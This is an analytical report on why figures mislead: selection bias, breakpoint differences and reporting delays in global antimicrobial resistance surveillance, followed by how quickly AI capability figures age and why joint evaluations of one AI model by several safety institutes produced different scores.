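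- Individual records have one anonymous entry per isolate, with the MIC or zone diameter, the dates of admission and sampling, and codes for the hospital and laboratory.

A country that sends totals can add a second file with the number of patients sampled, including those whose cultures grew nothing. WHO encourages this because the file lets it calculate the number of resistant infections per 100,000 patients tested. Without the file, WHO can calculate only the share of bacteria that were resistant.

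WHO's latest figures cover bloodstream, urinary tract, gastrointestinal and gonorrhoeal infections. Unlike EARS-Net, GLASS includes urine samples, although the manual says these samples give resistance rates that are too high.

### Two rulebooks in one total

GLASS accepts results under either CLSI's or EUCAST's rules and asks laboratories to use the latest breakpoints. A country that sends totals tells WHO which rules it follows, and individual records list the rules used at each site. But WHO can't convert totals from one system to the other, because the totals contain only letter categories. A EUCAST I and a CLSI I go into the same column even though they mean different things.

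Two features of GLASS limit the damage. The first is that its resistance rate counts only R:

resistance rate = R / (S + I + R)

Classing ordinary *Pseudomonas* as I, as EUCAST does, therefore doesn't inflate the rate, and the two systems' different letters for colistin in *E. coli* don't affect it either. GLASS's choice of drugs also reduces the gap between the systems. Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, which caused the largest gap for *E. coli* in Vientiane, is not on the GLASS list for that species. The list does include third-generation cephalosporins, and the two systems gave nearly identical rates for ceftriaxone in Vientiane.

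Ciprofloxacin is more of a problem, particularly for trends. WHO's trends run from 2018 to 2023, so in countries that follow CLSI, part of a trend can come from CLSI's 2019 revision of the breakpoints. WHO says its model adjusts for population structure, surveillance coverage and the distribution of resistance among patient groups, but doesn't mention breakpoints. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* also cautions that breakpoints differ between the laboratories contributing to the GLASS figures. The manual recommends that countries keep their MICs and zone diameters, which would at least let them recalculate their own trends.

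### One infection in six

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections since 2016. For 2023, the most recent year it covers, 104 countries and territories sent data, up from 25 for 2016. The 104 contain over 70% of the world's population, but participation varies greatly by region. The last column shows the median resistance rate across the combinations of infection, species and drug that WHO tracks.

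| WHO region | Countries with 2023 data | Participation | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 37.0% | 9.1% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 57.4% | 19.6% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 31.1% |

A region with low participation may still have laboratories. Latin America, for example, has its own surveillance network, ReLAVRA. High participation doesn't guarantee good data, since a country counts as taking part even if it reports from only one hospital. WHO scored how complete each country's data were, including whether they covered all the infections and gave patients' details, and the overall score was 53.8%. Only 48 of the 104 countries said they had all the basic parts of a surveillance system, such as quality checks on their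 laboratories.

The report's best-known finding is that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. This figure appears to be the median of 93 resistance rates, one for each combination of infection, species and drug, rather than a count of infections. The median is 17.2%, and the middle half of the rates range from 3.5% to 39.5%.

Gonorrhoea shows how misleading such a median can be. WHO puts median resistance in gonorrhoea at about 0.8%, yet 75.0% of infections are resistant to ciprofloxacin. The median is low because resistance is below 1% for four of the six drugs. If WHO dropped some of those four, the median would rise without any change in the bacteria.

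The rates for single combinations of bacterium and antibiotic are more useful to a doctor. In bloodstream infections, WHO estimates that 44.8% of *E. coli* and 55.2% of *K. pneumoniae* are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, which many hospitals give before test results arrive. In Africa both figures exceed 70%.

### Who gets a culture

All of these rates describe only patients whose doctors sent a sample to a laboratory. Where doctors order cultures only after a first antibiotic has failed, most patients with susceptible infections recover without being tested and are not counted.

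Suppose 1,000 people have an infection and 10% of the infections are resistant. Doctors take cultures from half of the patients with resistant infections and a tenth of those with susceptible ones.

| | Infections | Cultured |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 100 | 50 |
| Susceptible | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The laboratory finds resistance in 50 of 140 cultures, or 36%, although it makes no mistakes. In general, if *p* is the true rate and a resistant infection is *k* times as likely to be cultured as a susceptible one, then

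measured rate = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Here *k* is 5. With the same *k*, a true rate of 1% would appear as 4.8%, and a true rate of 30% as 68%. The total number of cultures isn't in the formula, so if the hospital took twice as many in the same pattern, it would still measure 36%, with a narrower margin of error. Having 23 million infections in GLASS therefore does not reduce this bias.

Samples can be highly selected, as they were at a large referral hospital in Kigali, Rwanda. In *The prevalence and clinical context of antimicrobial resistance amongst medical inpatients*, Bizimungu, Crook and colleagues (2024) followed 122 adults there with fever and a positive culture. When doctors took the sample, 98% were already on an antibiotic, typically for three days, and two thirds were on ceftriaxone. Among Gram-negative bacteria, the main group found, 73% of isolates were resistant to ceftriaxone.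 But an effective drug may clear susceptible bacteria before they can be cultured, so some of that resistance rate reflects the treatment.

Lim, Hantrakun and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of low blood culture usage on rates of antimicrobial resistance*, estimated the size of the effect with records from a Thai hospital that took many cultures, 82 per 1,000 patient-days. They simulated a hospital with fewer resources by keeping only 10% of each patient's first round of cultures, along with all the later rounds. This left 26 cultures per 1,000 patient-days. These are the shares of bloodstream infections resistant to third-generation cephalosporins:

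| | All cultures | With 10% of first cultures |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 44% | 57% |
| *K. pneumoniae* | 51% | 75% |

By contrast, the estimated incidence of resistant *E. coli* infections fell by 75%, from 9.5 to 2.4 per 100,000 people, because the laboratory missed most of them.

The simulation probably understates the effect. It dropped first cultures at random, whereas a real doctor with few culture bottles would use them on the sickest patients. Many countries, including several in the CAESAR network, also take far fewer cultures than the simulated hospital.

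Laboratories can add a similar bias through the drugs they choose to test. To save money, some test a last-resort drug only on isolates that resist the usual one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 *E. coli* isolates resist ceftriaxone, and 20 of those 400 but none of the other 600 resist meropenem. A laboratory that tests meropenem on all 1,000 will report 2% resistance, and one that tests it only on the 400 will report 5%. GLASS counts only the isolates a laboratory tested for a given drug, so it would record 5% for the second laboratory.

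### What a model can repair

WHO puts the rates that countries send through a Bayesian model before publishing estimates. The model combines the data with stated assumptions and gives each estimate a range of plausible values. For example, the estimated rate of resistance to third-generation cephalosporins in *E. coli* is 44.8%, with a range of 39.3% to 50.4%.

Resistance varies between age groups and between men and women, so a country whose samples come mostly from one group will get a rate that doesn't fit its whole population. One of the model's adjustments corrects for this using the country's actual age and sex structure. The correction is sound as long as the country has recorded its patients' age and sex and tested enough people in each group.

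The other main adjustment is for surveillance coverage, defined here as the number of infections with test results per million people. Across 95 countries, those with lower coverage report much more resistance in bloodstream infections (correlation −0.74). The model estimates this relationship and uses it to predict what resistance would be if coverage were higher, as Gwen Knight explains in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report*, a commentary for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

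The accuracy of that prediction depends on the model's assumption about why low coverage and high resistance go together. If scarce testing makes resistance look more common than it is, the model should lower the estimate. But countries with few laboratories also tend to have crowded hospitals, poor sanitation and antibiotics on sale without a prescription, all of which can cause real resistance. WHO found an even stronger correlation, −0.77, between resistance and an index of access to basic health services. A model that uses only coverage can't separate bias from the effects of poverty, so it could remove real resistance from a poor country's estimate or leave bias in.

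Coverage is also a poor guide to *k*, the extra chance that a resistant infection has of being cultured. Two countries could report the same number of results per million, one by testing every feverish patient in a few hospitals and the other by testing only patients whose treatment had failed, in many hospitals. Their biases would be very different, but the coverage adjustment would be the same for both.

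To tell such countries apart, WHO would need to know which patients had taken antibiotics before the culture. Lim and colleagues recommend reporting this. In their data on *E. coli* bloodstream infections caught in hospital, 30% of infections were resistant if doctors took the culture within a day of starting antibiotics, and 79% if they took it later. But GLASS's individual records have no standard field for prior treatment, and the dates of admission and sampling are only a rough substitute.

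*Prioritization of antimicrobial resistance surveillance of gram-negative pathogens* describes a model that estimates national resistance rates, even for countries with hardly any data, from 178 indicators of wealth, governance, sanitation and health care. Its predictions matched existing national data fairly well, explaining 65 to 93% of the variation for most combinations of bacteria and antibiotics. But if the data from poor countries come from patients whose treatment failed, a model trained on them will reproduce that bias. The model can help decide where to build laboratories, which is its purpose, but it can't replace them.

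WHO's better remedy is to change who gets tested. Its manual proposes national surveys of randomly chosen hospitals, with or without laboratories. For up to a year, staff take blood from every patient who meets a fixed definition of suspected infection and send the samples to the nearest reliable laboratory. This would bring *k* close to 1 among hospital patients, but would still miss people who never reach a hospital or who treat themselves with drugs from a pharmacy.

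Such surveys are large. To measure a resistance rate near 50% to within five percentage points, a survey needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

infections with the species in question. In the Thai hospital, 1,045 of the 81,036 patients with blood cultures had *K. pneumoniae*. At that rate, finding 384 cases would take almost 30,000 patients, and more if the patients within each hospital resembled one another.

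### Are the high rates real?

Knight calls this the "elephant in the AMR data room". Routine surveillance over-represents patients whose first treatment has failed, and the countries with the weakest surveillance report the most resistance. If the high rates result from which patients are tested, doctors in those countries may give up cheap drugs that still work and turn to carbapenems, whose overuse causes further resistance. If the high rates are real, patients are dying because the usual drugs have failed, and waiting for better data would lead to more deaths.

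Other studies only partly answer this question. WHO reviewed the published literature and found even higher resistance than in GLASS, most likely because the published studies over-represent large teaching hospitals. *Prevalence of Antimicrobial Resistance in Gram-Negative Bacteria Bloodstream Infections in Peru* reports that Peruvian hospitals take too few blood cultures and that its own resistance rates may therefore be too high.

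Better evidence comes from places where doctors took cultures more freely. In 2019, an earlier team at the Kigali hospital paid for cultures from 647 adults with suspected infections, so getting one did not depend on being able to pay. They found ceftriaxone resistance in 76% of Gram-negative bacteria, about the same as the 73% that Bizimungu's team found later. But resistance may be more common in these adults than in other patients, because 65% of them had taken antibiotics in the previous 30 days and many patients reach a referral hospital only after treatment elsewhere has failed. *Blood culture surveillance in a secondary care hospital in Benin* reports "alarmingly high" resistance at a small hospital in a semi-rural area, where referral after failed treatment is less of a concern.

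A rough calculation also suggests that bias is not the whole explanation. The increase in the Thai simulation corresponds to a *k* of about 1.7 for *E. coli* and 2.9 for *K. pneumoniae*. WHO estimates that 70.7% of *E. coli* and 77.8% of *K. pneumoniae* in African bloodstream infections are resistant to cephalosporins. If those estimates still contained a bias of that size, the true rates would be about 59% and 55%. Even with a *k* of 5, about a third of the *E. coli* would be resistant. One Thai hospital can't represent a continent, but the selection would have to be extreme to turn a low rate into 70%.

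Trends can also test the explanation. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of bloodstream infections with test results per million people rose by a median of 20% a year. As testing spreads, laboratories should test more ordinary patients, and the measured resistance rate should fall. In the invented example, suppose doctors later culture 60% of the resistant infections and 20% of the susceptible ones, so *k* drops from 5 to 3. If the true rate stays at 10%, the measured rate falls from 36% to 25%. The measured rate would stay at 36% only if the true rate rose to almost 16%.

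WHO found rising resistance in 40% of the combinations of bacterium and antibiotic it tracked from 2018 to 2023. In *K. pneumoniae*, resistance to imipenem, a carbapenem, rose by 15.3% a year, fast enough to double in about five years. Knight argues that a rise that persists while testing widens is harder to explain as bias. Bias could produce such a rise only if the selection of patients for testing became less representative as testing spread.

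That could happen in some places. New surveillance sites may be intensive care units with unusually resistant bacteria, and the manual warns that adding sites can itself change the rates. Knight makes an exception when laboratories are looking for one particular resistant strain.

But resistance did not rise for every drug, which makes a general testing effect less likely. In *K. pneumoniae*, resistance to the cephalosporin cefotaxime hardly changed over the same years (−0.3% a year). Laboratories often test cefotaxime and carbapenems on the same isolates, so a change in which patients had cultures should have moved both resistance rates. The rise in carbapenem resistance is therefore probably real, and it is better established than the level of resistance in any one poor country.

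### Laboratories and money

A study of 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, reported by WHO, found that only 1.3% of clinical laboratories are assigned to test for bacteria. Of those, 18% have an automated machine for susceptibility tests, which is about one in 400 of all clinical laboratories. A laboratory without the machine can still contribute by testing with disks, but to grow bacteria it needs trained staff, a steady supply of materials and samples that arrive in time.

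WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) gives the results of a survey that 183 countries completed in 2026. Of these, 173 have a national resistance plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 36% have a national reference laboratory equipped to test the bacteria and fungi on WHO's list. The 2030 target is for 80% of countries to be able to do this testing. Because the question covers fungi too, some countries that can test only bacteria may have answered no. But governments assessed themselves, and they have reasons to overstate what they can do.

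In the same survey, 22% of countries said their plan had the funding it needed and was being carried out in full. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, reports that a draft agreement for a ministerial meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, on 6–8 December 2026 puts the share of adequately financed plans lower, at about 10%. The two figures must be based on different standards of adequate funding, since plans that are both adequately funded and fully carried out should be rarer than plans that are adequately funded.

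Much of the surveillance in poorer countries has depended on a few rich governments. Germany, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom paid for the GLASS manual. The British money came through the Fleming Fund, an aid programme that has helped countries in Africa and Asia build laboratories and collect resistance data. In 2025 the British government announced that it would stop financing the fund as part of its foreign aid cuts. Fletcher also reports budget cuts at the UN agencies responsible for addressing resistance.

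WHO wants countries to pay for most of this work themselves, with help from international sources such as the Pandemic Fund. The Abuja draft also asks governments to include work on resistance in their regular budgets and to report their data routinely. If domestic money doesn't replace the aid, small hospitals far from the capital will probably stop reporting first. The remaining data would then come mostly from large teaching hospitals, and a country's measured resistance could rise just because smaller hospitals had stopped reporting.

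## How old are the figures when they arrive?

A hospital usually knows within a few days whether the *E. coli* in a patient's blood is resistant. The same isolate enters the European figures about a year and a half later, and the global figures even later. The breakpoint the laboratory applied may also be out of date, sometimes by more than ten years.

### From the patient to the November report

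Merk (2025), who works on EARS-Net at ECDC, sent national officials the minutes of a meeting that set out the year's timetable. For isolates from 2024 it ran as follows:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Laboratories test the isolates | January to December 2024 |
| National centres gather and check the results | January to June 2025 |
| ECDC sends out its call for data | 13 May 2025 |
| The call closes | 1 July 2025 |
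| ECDC and the countries finish correcting errors | 15 August 2025 |
| ECDC freezes the database and starts its analysis | 16 August 2025 |
| Results appear in ECDC's online atlas | 13 October 2025 |
| ECDC publishes the annual report | 18 November 2025 |

An isolate from the middle of 2024 was sixteen and a half months old when ECDC's report came out. Six of those months passed before the year ended, another six before the call for data closed, and the rest while ECDC checked and analysed the data and wrote the report. The report remains the latest for a year, so its average isolate is more than 28 months old when the next report replaces it.

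ECDC times the report for European Antibiotic Awareness Day, 18 November. In 2026 it marked the day with *Urgent action needed to safeguard the effectiveness of antibiotics*. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030*, published in a journal the next day, gave the EU figures for 2025. The journal had received the article on 12 November, so peer review and publication added only a week to the figures' age.

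At the meeting in May 2025, ECDC asked national experts whether the call could close earlier. The Irish and Czech members thought 15 May was possible, which would have saved only six or seven weeks. The Polish member said Poland's data arrive at the end of April and need two months of checking, though 15 June might work. The German member ruled out a change for 2026 because large countries have so much to check.

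Some members did not want faster reporting. Germany's member called resistance a slow pandemic that doesn't need more timely European surveillance, and the Norwegian chair agreed, adding that speed matters more within each country. Ireland's member said there were no resources for quarterly reporting. The EU's governments, however, have asked for real-time data "where appropriate" by 2030.

Global figures take longer to arrive. WHO published the GLASS results for 2023 in October 2025, when the average isolate was about 27 months old. In November 2026, WHO (2026) was still using the 2023 figure of one resistant infection in six, which was by then more than 40 months old. WHO printed the year beside the figure, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake it for the current rate.

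### Two surveys of carbapenem resistance

EARS-Net's S, I and R categories don't show why a bacterium is resistant, so ECDC and its partners occasionally collect carbapenem-resistant strains from across Europe and sequence their genomes. They collected one set in 2019 from more than 300 hospitals in 36 countries, according to The Microbiologist, a news site. The main journal articles, one on *K. pneumoniae* and one on *E. coli*, are dated June 2026, about seven years later.

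Part of that time went into training national laboratories and testing their quality, which many needed before they could do this work routinely. The COVID-19 pandemic began soon after the sampling and probably caused delays too.

The next survey was much faster. Hospitals collected strains from October to December 2025, ECDC analysed what countries had sent by 22 April 2026, and preliminary results came out in June as ECDC's *Changing carbapenemase distribution in Klebsiella pneumoniae and Escherichia coli in the EU/EEA* (2026). The strains were about seven months old. These are the shares of isolates, all I or R to carbapenems, that carried genes for the main carbapenem-destroying enzymes:

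| Species and enzyme | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae*, NDM | 20% | 50% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, KPC | 50% | 25% |
| *E. coli*, OXA-48 type | 32% | 52% |

In June 2026, doctors could read detailed articles in which KPC was the most common enzyme in European *K. pneumoniae*, and a short report showing that NDM had overtaken it. The difference affects treatment because several newer drugs, including meropenem-vaborbactam, do not work against NDM. A hospital that chose its reserve drugs from the 2019 results could have stocked the wrong ones.

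ECDC gave up some coverage and detail to publish sooner. The preliminary results cover 21 countries instead of 36, the sampling protocol is simpler, and the survey no longer collects strains resistant only to colistin. The mix of countries also changed. Italy supplied 278 of the 900 *K. pneumoniae* isolates in 2019 but only 118 of 1,139 in 2025, while Germany's contribution rose from 33 to 207.

Italy's smaller share cannot explain the rise in NDM. Even if none of Italy's 2019 isolates carried NDM and all of its 2025 isolates did, the proportion with NDM in the other countries would still have risen from 28% (177 of 622 isolates) to 44% (451 of 1,021). The growth in German and French isolates could account for some of the remaining increase. The *E. coli* comparison is weaker because the 2019 figure for these countries comes from only 134 isolates.

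The fast 2026 survey also depended on the earlier, slower one. National laboratories could report quickly because they had built up their sequencing capacity between the two surveys.

### Old breakpoints in hospital machines

A new isolate can get an outdated classification. In 2010, CLSI lowered its meropenem breakpoints for *E. coli* and its relatives, so an isolate with an MIC of 4 mg/L changed from susceptible to resistant. The FDA recognised the change in 2013, but most American laboratories use automated machines, and the breakpoints in the machines' software still had to be updated.

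FDA breakpoint revisions usually take one to nine years to reach commercial machines, according to *A Multicenter Comparison of Carbapenem-Nonsusceptible Enterobacterales and Pseudomonas aeruginosa Rates* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2022). They can take longer. In *Evaluation of MicroScan and VITEK 2 systems for susceptibility testing of Enterobacterales*, Richter, Dominguez and colleagues (2025) tested two common systems whose software still had the pre-2010 meropenem breakpoint. VITEK's maker had introduced new test cards in autumn 2023 that will eventually force laboratories to stop using the old ones.

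Surveys of American hospitals and laboratories show that the new breakpoints spread slowly. The figure for 2012 comes from *Trends in resistant Enterobacteriaceae and Acinetobacter species in hospitalized patients*. The figures for 2015 to 2019 come from *The Practical Problem With Carbapenem Testing and Reporting Accurate Bacterial Susceptibilities* (Redell and Tillotson, 2022). The last figure, which also covers other drugs whose breakpoints CLSI revised up to 2019, comes from *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals* (Nkwata, England and colleagues, 2024).

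| Date | Surveyed | Using revised breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | 25 community hospitals | 20% |
| 2015–2016 | 128 Californian hospitals | 72% |
| 2016 | Almost 5,000 hospitals | about 77% |
| 2019 | 982 laboratories | 62% |
| 2022 | 741 hospitals | 75–93%, depending on drug and species |

The groups differ, so the dip in 2019 does not mean that laboratories went back to old breakpoints. The Californian hospitals that had switched took a median of 55 months to do so. Many of the laboratories in the 2019 survey had no plans to update. A year after health officials in California approached laboratories still using old carbapenem breakpoints, 16 of 34 had changed. Some of the others had assumed that the manufacturer updated the machine automatically.

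Manufacturers had reasons to delay adding revised breakpoints. The FDA doesn't require them to update, and a company that does must test its machine again and get FDA clearance. Humphries and Simner point out that an updated machine also lost its existing clearance for any combination of drug and species without an FDA breakpoint. A laboratory can validate the new breakpoint itself, but that takes staff time, and the machine's panel must include low enough concentrations.

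Updates for the antibiotic cefazolin were delayed for another reason. CLSI lowered its susceptible breakpoint to 1 mg/L in 2010, and the FDA agreed, but that value falls within the wild type, the range of results for bacteria without acquired resistance. A machine would therefore have struggled to give repeatable results and get clearance. CLSI raised the breakpoint to 2 mg/L in 2011, based on a higher dose. The FDA recognised the new value only in October 2021, and the software for the 2023 VITEK cards still listed 1 mg/L.

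Accreditation has put more pressure on laboratories than the FDA has. In 2021 the College of American Pathologists, which accredits many of them, added a rule requiring current breakpoints from 1 January 2024. Laboratories under US regulations have three years from the date the FDA publishes an update (Newitt, 2023). Even if the rule had existed in 2010, a laboratory could still have kept the old meropenem breakpoint until 2016. The other main improvement is the FDA's broad recognition of CLSI's standards in January 2025, which shortens the wait before the three years begin. US law also lets manufacturers use the breakpoints on the FDA's list to support their applications (Federal Register, 2025).

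### What the old breakpoints cost

Gupta's team used CLSI's current table to reclassify the MICs that 326 American facilities recorded from 2016 to 2020. For *E. coli* and its relatives, the share susceptible to meropenem and similar drugs fell only from 98.9% to 98.4%. But the facilities had reported 8,973 of the 33,858 non-susceptible isolates, more than a quarter, as susceptible. For *P. aeruginosa*, they had missed about a tenth of the non-susceptible isolates.

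Three of the five authors work for a company that makes testing machines. The method probably understates the problem, though, because the team had to leave out isolates with results such as "4 or less", which laboratories with old panels are the most likely to produce.

Nkwata and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), compared hospitals instead. Carbapenem non-susceptibility in *P. aeruginosa* was 14.9% in hospitals that had adopted the revised breakpoints and 10.1% in the others. Hospitals that update promptly may also treat sicker patients, so the breakpoints may not explain the whole gap. But Gupta's figures are fairly consistent with a gap of that size. Reclassification raised the *P. aeruginosa* rate by 1.6 points across all the facilities. If a third of them had been using old breakpoints, the rate in that third would have risen by nearly five points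 on average.

The harm to patients is harder to measure. Gupta and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the odds of death rose by about half with each doubling of the meropenem MIC. The studies were small, and the patients with higher MICs may have been sicker to begin with. Redell, who works for a drug company, and Tillotson cite a simulation of Orange County, California. It estimated that a 32-month delay in changing the carbapenem breakpoints would lead to 1,821 additional carriers of resistant bacteria, because hospitals would not have known which carriers to isolate. Most carriers do not fall ill, so the number of additional infections would be lower.

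Slow adoption also makes breakpoint drift harder to spot. When laboratories change one by one over more than a decade, a revision looks like a gradual rise in resistance instead of a sudden jump. Reclassifying the recorded MICs solves this problem too. *Evaluation of minimum inhibitory concentration data* (Ali, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CDC has been checking whether its data are complete enough to do this.

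The same problem can recur each time breakpoints are revised. CLSI lowered its breakpoints for gentamicin and two related drugs in 2023, and Richter's team left the new breakpoints out of its study because the FDA had not recognised them. *Impact of Outdated Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) Breakpoint Implementation* reports that laboratories using old tables miss resistance, particularly to gentamicin.

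### How fast a figure goes out of date

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the measured quantity is changing. If it grows by a constant rate *g* a year and the figure is *t* months old, then

current value = published value × (1 + *g*)^(*t*/12)

WHO estimates that resistance to imipenem in *K. pneumoniae* grew by about 15% a year. The GLASS figures are 27 months old when they are published. At that growth rate, resistance would rise by 37% in 27 months, so a published rate of 10% would correspond to a current rate of 13.7%.

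Some quantities in AI change much faster. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table gives the factor by which each quantity would have grown since it was measured.

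| Age of the figure | Growing 15% a year | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.04 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.07 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 1.15 | 10 |
| 27 months | 1.37 | 181 |

At the growth rate METR reports, an AI figure becomes as outdated in seven weeks as a resistance rate growing 15% a year does in 27 months.

The last number in the table is not a reliable forecast. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new and harder tasks, but it shows how far off a projection from a recent growth rate can be after 20 months. The trend also comes largely from software tasks, and a model with three times the time horizon is not necessarily three times as useful or as dangerous.

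Extrapolation is unreliable for resistance too, because a percentage can't grow past 100 and growth rates change. The EU incidence of cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* infections rose by an average of about 1% a year from 2019 to 2024, so projecting that rate forward would have missed most of the jump in 2025.

### Which uses can wait

A delay of a year or two in resistance figures is usually acceptable for treatment guidelines. A committee that avoids a drug once a fifth of isolates resist it will rarely change its advice when the rate moves from 12% to 14%. Hospitals can also follow their own results continuously. The delay is dangerous when the type of resistance changes, as it did with NDM, because a drug can then stop working while the overall rate of carbapenem resistance hardly moves.

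The EU's 2030 targets are measured against 2019. Late data do not make that comparison less fair, but they give governments fewer chances to correct their course. A policy that starts in January 2027 will first show up in the figures published in November 2028. On the present timetable, the result for 2030 will come out in November 2031, after the deadline.

An annual report is too slow to warn hospitals that a new resistant strain is spreading between them. They need to know within days or weeks so that they can isolate patients. ECDC therefore has a separate online system, EpiPulse Events, where countries post alerts about single outbreaks. Alerts are fast because nobody has to estimate coverage or agree on a denominator. However, they can't show how common a strain is, and they depend on a laboratory detecting it. Detection is a particular problem with OXA-244, the enzyme behind most of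 the OXA-48-type increase in *E. coli*. It reduces susceptibility to carbapenems only slightly, so a routine test can easily miss it while the strain spreads outside hospitals.

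## Why do two evaluations of the same AI model differ?

AI scores go out of date within months, but two scores for the same model can differ even in the same month. In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same school mathematics problems. The American institute found that the model solved 96.4% of them, while the Singaporean institute's first result was 89.9%.

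The institutes were running a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It held two larger joint tests in February and July 2025. The tests were meant mainly to improve testing methods, not to rank models, as the Australian Department of Industry explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Members compare settings and transcripts, so they can often find out why their results differ.

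### Same questions, different scores

The pilot used Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

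The teams went through each other's code and transcripts and traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and the program that picked the final answer out of the text. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Singapore's share of answers marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of those in its first run were due to the test rather than the model.

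The institutes deliberately chose different prompts for a second test, SQuAD2.0. In this test, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which can't be answered from the text. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
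|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times the margin either institute gave. Those margins leave out the effect of the prompt. The US standards agency, NIST, recommends statistical models that often estimate uncertainty more precisely, but they can account for the prompt's effect only if someone has tried more than one prompt.

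All three SQuAD2.0 scores are correct. The British score shows roughly what the model does with a plain request, and the American score shows what it can do when someone has worked on the prompt. The higher score is the better guide to the model's ability, provided the team did not tune its prompt on the same questions it used for scoring.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute's prompt used English examples of reasoning for every language, which may explain some of the gap.

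### Tasks, tools and budget

Evaluators have to make even more choices when they test an AI agent, which is a model that works in a loop, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The European Commission and institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK took part in the Network's July 2025 test of agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

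In the cybersecurity half of the test, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 puzzles at a professional level, and Intercode has 79, which proved much easier. The sites all began with ten attempts per puzzle and 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each site then changed one setting at a time.

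| What changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Largest effect of all |
| Extra instructions about reasoning | Not significant |
| Removing Python or the command line | Not significant |
| More randomness in the output | Model E got worse, Model F hardly changed |
| 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost none |

The prompt mattered less here than in the pilot, probably because the changes were smaller. The new prompts only added instructions about reasoning to an agent that already had its tools and a large budget. An agent without Python can also do much of the same work from the command line. The test covered only two models and few variations, so it may have missed moderate effects.

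Randomness affected Model E more than Model F, probably because of other settings. Model F's set-up excluded unlikely words whatever the level of randomness, while Model E's allowed them all. An evaluator who used the same high level for both would have put Model E at a disadvantage. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, swaps the two models, but the data in the full report show that Model E was the more sensitive one.

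The effect of the token budget depends on where the evaluator sets the limit. Seah and colleagues used the completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored with fewer tokens. With 125,000 tokens, Model F solved more than half of Intercode, but with 150,000, Models E and F each solved only about 5% of Cybench. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens. Doubling the budget barely helped Model E on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens on 81% of the attempts it failed.

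That result may not apply to newer models. UK AISI warns that a stronger model might benefit from tokens that these two wasted, in which case a low limit would understate its ability. It suggests testing a similar model at several limits first, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

The number of attempts matters too, because agents are inconsistent. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. For Model E the number was 39. An evaluator must therefore decide whether to report the average success rate or the share of puzzles solved at least once. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, then

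chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model always solves 30 of 100 puzzles, never solves 20, and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the other 50 on any attempt. Its average score is 40%. If an evaluator gives it ten attempts and counts a puzzle as solved when at least one succeeds, the score is about 75%, because the model has an 89% chance of solving each of those 50 at least once. If the evaluator requires all ten attempts to succeed, the score is 30%.

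Each of these scores has a practical use. The 75% is the relevant score for judging what a criminal could do with ten tries and a way to see which attempt worked, while the 30% is more relevant to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Two evaluators could publish 40% and 75% for this model without disagreeing about it.

### Who grades the answers

Unlike a mathematics problem, which has one right answer, a reply about tax fraud needs someone to judge whether it is harmful. Evaluators often use a second AI model for this. The Network's February 2025 test compared such an AI grader with people, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

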